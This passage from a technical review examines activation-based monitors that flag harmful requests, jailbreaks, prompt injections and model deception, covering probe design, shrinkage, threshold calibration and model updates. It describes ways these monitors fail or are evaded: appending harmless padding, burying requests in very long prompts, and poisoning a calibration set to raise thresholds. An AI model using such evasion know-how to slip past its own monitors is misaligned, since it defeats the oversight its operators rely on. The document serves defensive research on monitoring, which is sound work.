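Of the 38 readers, those that tracked refusals most closely also outperformed them by the most. Readers with a tracking measure of 0.25 or more had a gain of 0.04 to 0.10, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most 0.03. A monitor that tracks refusals closely is of limited use as an independent check because it tends to miss the same requests as the model. For each of three models, Mishra and colleagues found between 366 and 568 harmful requests with a justification, out of 750, that the model answered and that both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard (at both positions) missed.

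The theory of confounders explains much of the difference between the two methods. In the original recipe, refusal matches harm perfectly, so neither method can separate them. On held-out requests from the sources of the more varied sets, the median model refused 94% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If refusing shifts an activation by a vector $r$, refusal still contributes about $0.93\,r$ to the difference between the class averages, so the mean difference retains nearly all of the refusal signal. Logistic regression can use the few exceptions to distinguish refusal from harm and reduce its weight on $r$. Reducing that weight makes it a more faithful monitor of harm, but here it also removes a helpful signal.

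However, the mean difference isn't always this stable. When Mishra and colleagues read it at a single layer just before the reply, its AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.736 as the training set grew, so Latent Guard's stability must come partly from averaging over layers. Cross-validation may have chosen a different layer for the larger set, and scores at this position start to track refusals only about 40% to 50% of the way through the model.

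The comparison also depends on the mix of requests. The models refused only 5% of harmful requests that included a justification, and most activation monitors caught more. For harmful requests written in a different style, the models refused 65%, and most monitors at the end of the instruction caught fewer. With better labels for the replies, more harmful requests would count as refused, so the monitors' advantage just before the reply would probably shrink.

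### Harm signals in models that cannot refuse

Some information about harm is separate from refusal. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests a detector on small models whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The detector uses no harmful examples. It finds the direction of greatest variance among 200 harmless prompts, measures each new prompt's angle to that direction, and flags the prompt if the angle is unusual.

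Removing a model's ability to refuse hardly affected the detector. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was 0.952 in the edited version and 0.950 in the version that could still refuse. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the figures were 0.937 and 0.942. The base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored slightly higher than either version.

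These tests used standard benchmark prompts, which the word-count classifier in Mishra and colleagues' study also separated almost perfectly. They show that a detector can separate such prompts without a refusal signal, but they don't show that the remaining signal would still work if the prompts were reworded. Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other, so a monitor's weights for one model may not suit another.

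### Combining Fisher directions from every layer

A monitor can also use the way scores change across layers, instead of averaging over layers. The monitor by Mohammad and Bayazıt, mentioned in the third section, measures the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the Fisher direction at each layer. These scores tend to rise steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. A tiny neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of the sequence of scores, such as the final score, the total rise and the layer at which the score first becomes high.

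Mohammad and Bayazıt trained the monitor on one large dataset and tested it on eight, so most of the test data came from other datasets. The table shows the average F1 for each way of choosing the directions, with everything else unchanged.

| Direction at each layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, no shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
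| Naive Bayes | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Fisher, fixed shrinkage ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| Fisher, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Fisher's discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage outperforms the mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and differences of at least 0.5 points are statistically significant by Mohammad and Bayazıt's test. Correcting only for variances gave slightly worse results than the mean difference, so the advantage must come from correcting for correlations.

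Even random directions scored 77 to 80, so the small gap doesn't mean that the directions are almost equally good. The neural network can extract a lot of information from 32 or so projections of any kind, and it can compensate for a poor direction at one layer by using others. The difference between the methods would probably be larger in a monitor that applied a threshold to a single score, though either method could do better.

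Without shrinkage, Fisher's directions did much worse than random ones. Sampling error seems too small to explain this. The full training set has more than 10,000 examples, and by Dobriban and Wager's formula, estimating the covariance of 4,096 numbers from 10,000 examples would lower the SNR by about 23%. Rounding errors from inverting a nearly singular matrix may have contributed.

The best amount of shrinkage for small samples is also unclear. Mohammad and Bayazıt call Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage the best option when data are scarce, but with 100 training examples they report 79.6 for it and 81.7 for fixed shrinkage.

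The monitor reads the last token, so a user can make it less accurate by placing harmless text after a harmful request. Adding 200 tokens of such text lowered F1 from 86.3 to 81.5. This weakness doesn't depend on how the directions are chosen.

### Trigger words and unfamiliar datasets

Harm monitors can fail much more severely when the training data are narrow. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in seven models. Each training set combined harmless instructions from one dataset with harmful requests from another. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two datasets they had not been trained on.

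When the harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probes in six of the seven models flagged a larger share of an unfamiliar harmless dataset than of HarmBench, one of the two unfamiliar harmful datasets. For the largest Gemma model, the shares were 10.2% and 0%. The format of the prompts could explain this, whereas a badly placed threshold alone could not. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while the harmless training examples were mostly commands. A probe could separate the two by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless, and would then miss harmful commands.

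To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of requests with harmless words while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When the language model also rephrased the sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain a word usually associated with harm, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

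Changing the classifier made little difference. On one model, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all had 99% accuracy on familiar prompts and about 23% to 30% on those with harmless replacements. Wang and colleagues didn't test a mean-difference monitor. It could depend on sentence format even more than a fitted probe does if format accounts for much of the variation in activations.

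When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts from four datasets, including two on which the probes had failed, as harmful or harmless, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. So the probes failed because of their directions and the data used to find them, not because the models lacked the relevant information.

A wider range of training data helps but does not solve the problem. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, scams and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). They trained linear probes on the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. With all the datasets represented in training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The share caught fell to 85.4% when messages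 contained an average of 3.3 typing errors, including wrong punctuation and capital letters.

Leaving a dataset out of training reduced the probe's detection of malicious prompts far more than typing errors did. David and colleagues trained the probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. On the seven that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the average AUROC was 0.81. The probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though they reset the threshold for each dataset. Typing errors then lowered the catch rate by a further 3.5 percentage points on average. This smaller drop doesn't show that the probe is robust to typing errors, because on some datasets it already caught so few malicious prompts that its catch rate could hardly fall further.

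More complex probes transferred somewhat better. One that learns which tokens to attend to had an average AUROC of 0.92. But performance varied much more between datasets than between probes. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.5% on one unfamiliar dataset and 21.7% on another. All five types of probe scored below 3% on a dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools.

Changing where the linear probe reads also helped. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and then discarded the text so that it didn't affect the reply. On familiar datasets, this reduced the loss from typing errors from 12 percentage points to 0.6. On unfamiliar datasets, it raised the catch rate for prompts without added errors from 38.9% to 47.2%. They suggest that the fixed text gives the probe a more consistent context.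 A mean-difference monitor might benefit in the same way, since less irrelevant variation in the activations would mean less noise along its direction, but the study includes only fitted probes.

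## Choosing, calibrating and maintaining a monitor

The choice of penalty, layer and threshold determined the outcome of many of the comparisons so far. Whoever runs a monitor has to choose all three, usually before seeing labelled examples of the texts it will be used on, and check them again whenever the underlying model changes.

### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Ordinary cross-validation tests a monitor only on texts like its training data, and is often too easy to be useful. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Cross-validation can't identify the penalty that will transfer best when every penalty scores close to 1, as in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues on harmful requests.

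Probe settings that perform similarly on familiar data can perform very differently on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small neural network probe scored 0.58 when it read a middle layer and 0.56 when it read the last layer. When the probes were trained on tasks other than the one tested, the scores fell to 0.30 for the middle layer and 0.06 for the last.

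A better test leaves out a whole domain, meaning a source, format or type of request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving out each dataset in turn. The same loop can choose the amount of shrinkage:

1. Collect labelled texts from as many domains as possible, and reserve one or two domains for a final test.
2. List the candidates. These should include the mean difference, Fisher's discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and regularised discriminants with $\lambda$ from about 0.01 to 100 times the average variance. Add logistic regression with a similarly wide range of penalties.
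3. Leave out one of the remaining domains and build every candidate from the others. Recompute the standardisation too, and choose the layer without looking at the omitted domain.
4. Score the omitted domain. Record each candidate's AUROC and the share of harmful texts it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, then subtract the mean difference's result on the same domain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each domain and average the differences. Keep the best candidate, but prefer stronger shrinkage if the gain is smaller than its standard error.
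6. Rebuild the chosen monitor on all the development domains and test it once on the reserved ones.

Both baselines are necessary. The mean difference shows whether fitting helps. The shrunken discriminant helps explain any gain. If it does as well as logistic regression, correcting for the covariance is probably enough. Tuning it also takes little compute. Once the builder has rotated the axes as in the second section, the weights are $g_i/(\ell_i+\lambda)$, so the builder can test every value of $\lambda$ with one rotation per omitted domain.

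The subtraction in step 4 matters because some domains are much harder than others. When David and colleagues left out each of their 29 datasets in turn, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets, compared with about 0.01 across random splits. With a standard deviation of 0.28, the average over 29 datasets has a standard error of about 0.05, which could hide most of the differences between methods in earlier sections. Differences measured on the same domain should vary less, because a hard domain tends to lower every score. A single held-out domain, such as the maths questions in the sycophancy tests of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cannot show how much accuracy varies between domains.

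Pooling domains can also introduce a confounder. Suppose that domain $k$ supplies a share $a_k$ of the harmful texts and $b_k$ of the harmless ones, and that its format adds a vector $c_k$ to every activation. The pooled mean difference then contains

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)\,c_k .$$

If one dataset contains only harmful prompts and another only harmless ones, a monitor built from them also picks up the difference in their formats. Computing a mean difference within each domain and averaging the results removes this format difference, as matched pairs do for individual texts. This requires both harmful and harmless prompts in every domain, and many public datasets don't have both.

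Leaving out one dataset is still a fairly mild test, because the others may closely resemble it. Stacey and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and made its contents progressively less similar to the test data. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 with the test dataset left out, and 0.35 after training on several datasets from other tasks. The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training, and only one method ever beat it on unfamiliar short answers. The comparison should include a baseline of this kind where one exists, and the reserved domains should differ from the development domains at least as much as real traffic might.

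Labelled examples from the monitored traffic would be more useful than any of the above. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose which components a probe could use, but fitted the probe's weights on other data. This raised AUROC by 0.22 on insider-trading reports and by 0.23 on sandbagging. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound because choosing the components this way requires labels from the target dataset.

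Sometimes there are too few positive examples to hold any out. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses no separate validation set in its main tests for this reason. A mean difference or a discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage has an advantage here because neither requires a search over penalties.

### Setting the threshold

A distribution shift can make a monitor raise far more false alarms even if it ranks texts as well as before. Suppose harmless texts have Gaussian scores and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the monitor flags 9% of harmless texts.

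How much this matters depends on how rare harmful texts are. The table assumes that one text in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor initially catches 80% of harmful texts. The monitor's AUROC is 0.99 in every row.

| Change in all scores, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate | Harmful texts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 44% | 9% |
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
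| +0.5 | 3.4% | 91% | 0.3% |
| +1 | 9% | 97% | 0.1% |

Even with no shift, 10,000 texts produce about 100 false alarms and 0.8 real ones. For half the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%. Such an alarm shouldn't block a user automatically, but it can justify a more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues combined their probes for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the cases where the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

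Both the mean difference and learned probes are vulnerable to such shifts. If the average harmless activation moves by a vector $m$, the average score moves by

$$\frac{w^\top m}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

standard deviations. The labels determine how the classes differ, but they say nothing about $m$. For example, take the confounder example from the fourth section and suppose that all texts become longer, raising the second number by one standard deviation. If that number has a variance of 9, the mean difference's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 9% and Fisher's to 5%. If the variance is 1/9, the mean difference's rate rises to only 1.3%, while Fisher's is still 5%.

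Thresholds set on curated prompts can produce more false alarms than intended on prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on each of four open chat models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, but the false-alarm rates on two collections of real chatbot traffic were 12% to 26%. This may be partly because the probes' harmless training examples included Dolly prompts, which could have given other Dolly prompts unusually low scores.

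Resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% or less, but the probes then missed many more attacks. The table shows averages over 12 jailbreak families.

| Model | AUROC | Caught, 5% threshold from Dolly | Caught, 5% threshold from real traffic | Caught, 1% threshold from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.95 | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 88% | 68% | 42% |
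| Mistral | 0.88 | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 0.89 | 77% | 40% | 19% |

These averages include some complete failures. On Vicuna, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 for one family of attacks that append a disruptive string of text to each request, but it caught none of them at the 5% threshold, because these attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. Operators should therefore check the catch rate for each type of attack at the threshold they plan to use.

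The threshold also needs enough harmless examples. The most cautious threshold that a sample of $m$ harmless scores can supply is the highest score in it. That threshold is too low if all $m$ scores happen to miss the top share $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this risk below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this standard result to calculate that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% rate and 2,995 for 0.1%. A threshold set at the sample maximum may catch very little, so more cases are better in practice.

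An agent may trigger a check many times during one task, and a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes about 40% per task over ten independent checks. Real checks within a task are correlated, so texts from the same task don't count as independent cases. It is safer to take the highest score from each harmless task and set the threshold on those maxima.

Gao did this for a tool-using agent that might follow instructions hidden in the data it reads, with ten attempts at each task. A threshold certified for a 10% false-alarm rate on 100 harmless cases gave a rate of 18.7% on the test cases. Gao calculated that a rate this high would occur about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution. The certificate covers only sampling error, so the calibration cases have to come from the traffic the monitor will see. A second monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request,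 had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

The operator also has to decide how to weigh different errors. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They chose the thresholds on different data from the final tests, so the reported error rates include some of the errors that arise when a threshold doesn't transfer to new data.

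### Long inputs and varied training data

Kramár and colleagues at Google trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts. They then hid harmful requests in code, in prompts that were often close to a million tokens long, and the standard probe designs missed nearly all of these requests.

Averaging over tokens causes much of the problem. A 200-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up 0.02% of the average activation, so its effect on the score is 4,500 times smaller than it would be alone. This applies to any linear monitor, including a mean difference, because the dilution doesn't depend on the weights. Taking the highest score instead avoids dilution, but gives a long harmless text many more chances to produce a high score.

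| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest average in a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

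The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network, then learn how much weight to give each token. Ordinary attention still spreads some weight over a huge number of irrelevant tokens. Restricting attention to short windows and taking the highest window score fixed most of this problem without any long prompts in the training data. Adding long prompts worked slightly better, but training took 22 times the resources because the long prompts' activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

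Neither solution helped with every kind of shift. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and the linear average missed 48%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. For a typical design, this lowered the test error by 0.003 compared with the median starting point, while the gap between the best design and the linear average was 0.039. Having no random starting point is therefore a minor advantage for a mean difference if the monitor averages over the wrong tokens.

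In several experiments, changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the method. Replacing the linear probe with an attention probe lowered the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 88%, and adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data lowered it to 1%. Variety can help even when the number of examples stays the same. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, training on several datasets instead of one from the same task raised the middle-layer probe's score on short answers from 0.26 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.35 for Gemma. It didn't help on long answers, where the scores were close to chance either way.

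Adding more data of one type can also make a monitor worse at detecting other types. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that ranks each prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 stored examples. They replaced 200 of its harmful examples with prompts modelled on the attacks with disruptive strings, then reset the 5% threshold. On Llama 3, the share of those attacks that the detector caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average on the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, it caught fewer of the targeted attacks than before, and its average on the other families fell from 47% to 10%. This detector isn't linear, but with any monitor it makes sense to repeat the tests on all the other domains after adding data to address one weakness.

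### Small numerical differences

An unchanged model can produce different activations for the same input because computers round the result of each calculation, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 sentiment and spam probes on three open models and tested them under different combinations of these settings.

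At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' decisions changed. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 across all the tests. Decisions about generated text were less stable because rounding sometimes changed which token the model chose, after which the two runs produced different text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests processed together caused 25% of runs to diverge by the twentieth token. Probe decisions changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged, but in no more than 0.15% where the tokens matched.

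The probes were therefore stable when they read the same text. Someone investigating an alarm on a model's output should score the saved text rather than regenerate the reply, since the second reply may differ.

### Updates to the model

Fine-tuning a model degrades its probes more often than storing its weights at lower precision does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Probes that detected private information were the most fragile. Across all updates, their AUROC fell by that much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones resembling them.

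The most immediate problem after a model update can be a change in the probe's false-alarm rate at its old threshold, which AUROC can fail to show. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds at a 1% false-alarm rate and kept them through 16 public model updates, some tested on two datasets, for 18 comparisons in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of them.

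The largest increase came from replacing Mistral 7B's base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 40% to 79%. Under the Gaussian assumption, the change in false alarms corresponds to a rise of 1.3 standard deviations in the scores of harmless prompts. A later update to the instruction-following version reduced the share of harmful prompts caught by another probe from 74% to 37%, although that probe's AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

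Shire and Kim found that the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of these changes. If an update changes them to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the Gaussian estimate of the new false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right).$$

In a second set of updates, rescaling the old scores to the new average and standard deviation predicted the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests. It was that accurate in 17 of the 22 tests in which the rate had changed substantially.

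After a model update, the operator can reset the threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and using their new scores. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target without new labels. The stored prompts must resemble current traffic, and only trusted people should be able to edit them. If an attacker added just ten well-chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

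Resetting the threshold cannot repair a poor ranking. It isn't clear why Duan found large falls in AUROC after fine-tuning and Shire and Kim didn't, since the two studies used different models, data and amounts of fine-tuning. An operator may be able to repair the ranking by running the same unlabelled texts through the model from before and after fine-tuning, fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 of Duan's failing cases, though a probe could count as repaired after recovering only half of its lost AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of this method left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time, so an operator who uses it should still reset the threshold.

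### The cost of rebuilding

The operator can also rebuild the monitor from the original labelled texts. Recomputing a mean difference saves little computation compared with retraining a probe, although it is often presented as the low-compute option. Both methods require running the texts through the model. For 4,000 texts of 200 tokens each and a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes roughly $10^{16}$ operations, and averaging the activations takes only a few billion more.

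Refitting takes more compute, but not much compared with running the model. Shire and Kim tried eight penalties at every second layer, with five training samples for each, which comes to 680 fits for Mistral 7B. If each fit used the maximum of 2,000 steps, the total would be about $7\times10^{13}$ operations, less than 1% of the compute needed to run the texts through the model. Repeating the fits with each of ten domains left out would raise the share to about 6%.

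Labeling and testing take more work than refitting the monitor after a model update. Labels for harmful requests remain valid because they describe the texts. Labels for deception describe what the model did, so with either method the updated model needs new responses and new labels. Both methods also need a new threshold and a new check on held-out domains.

The main advantage of the mean difference is that fewer choices can go wrong when an operator rebuilds the monitor. It has no penalty that may need retuning for the new model, and no fit that might stop too early. A shrunken discriminant is nearly as simple if the operator keeps $\lambda$ at the same multiple of the average variance. For frequent small updates, an operator can reasonably reset the threshold each time, recompute the directions from stored texts, and search for a new penalty only if the probe's performance on held-out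 domains has fallen relative to the mean difference's.

### Moving a monitor to a different model

If a replacement model from another developer has activations of a different length, the old weights can't be applied to it. Even when the lengths match, the individual numbers represent different things in the two models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, although both models have activations of 4,096 numbers.

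Their solution describes each text by its relationship to a fixed set of 300 to 600 other texts, called anchors. For each text, they join the activations from all layers into one vector and measure the angle between it and each anchor's vector. A probe takes this list of angles as input. Rotating all of a model's activations would not change the angles, so two models can produce similar lists even if they use completely different axes. Setting up the monitor on a new model requires only one pass over the anchors and no labels.

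On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC in each group of tasks. For detecting unsafe replies, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on the other. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. When the researchers fine-tuned a model, the method lost less performance than ordinary probes did.

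Some transfers failed. A probe that predicted whether a model's maths solution would turn out to be correct had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached about 0.79. Bakker and Louizos tested only learned probes, though a builder could compute a mean difference from the same angles. The builder would need to test either monitor on some labelled cases from the new model before relying on it, because unlabelled data would not show that a transfer had failed.
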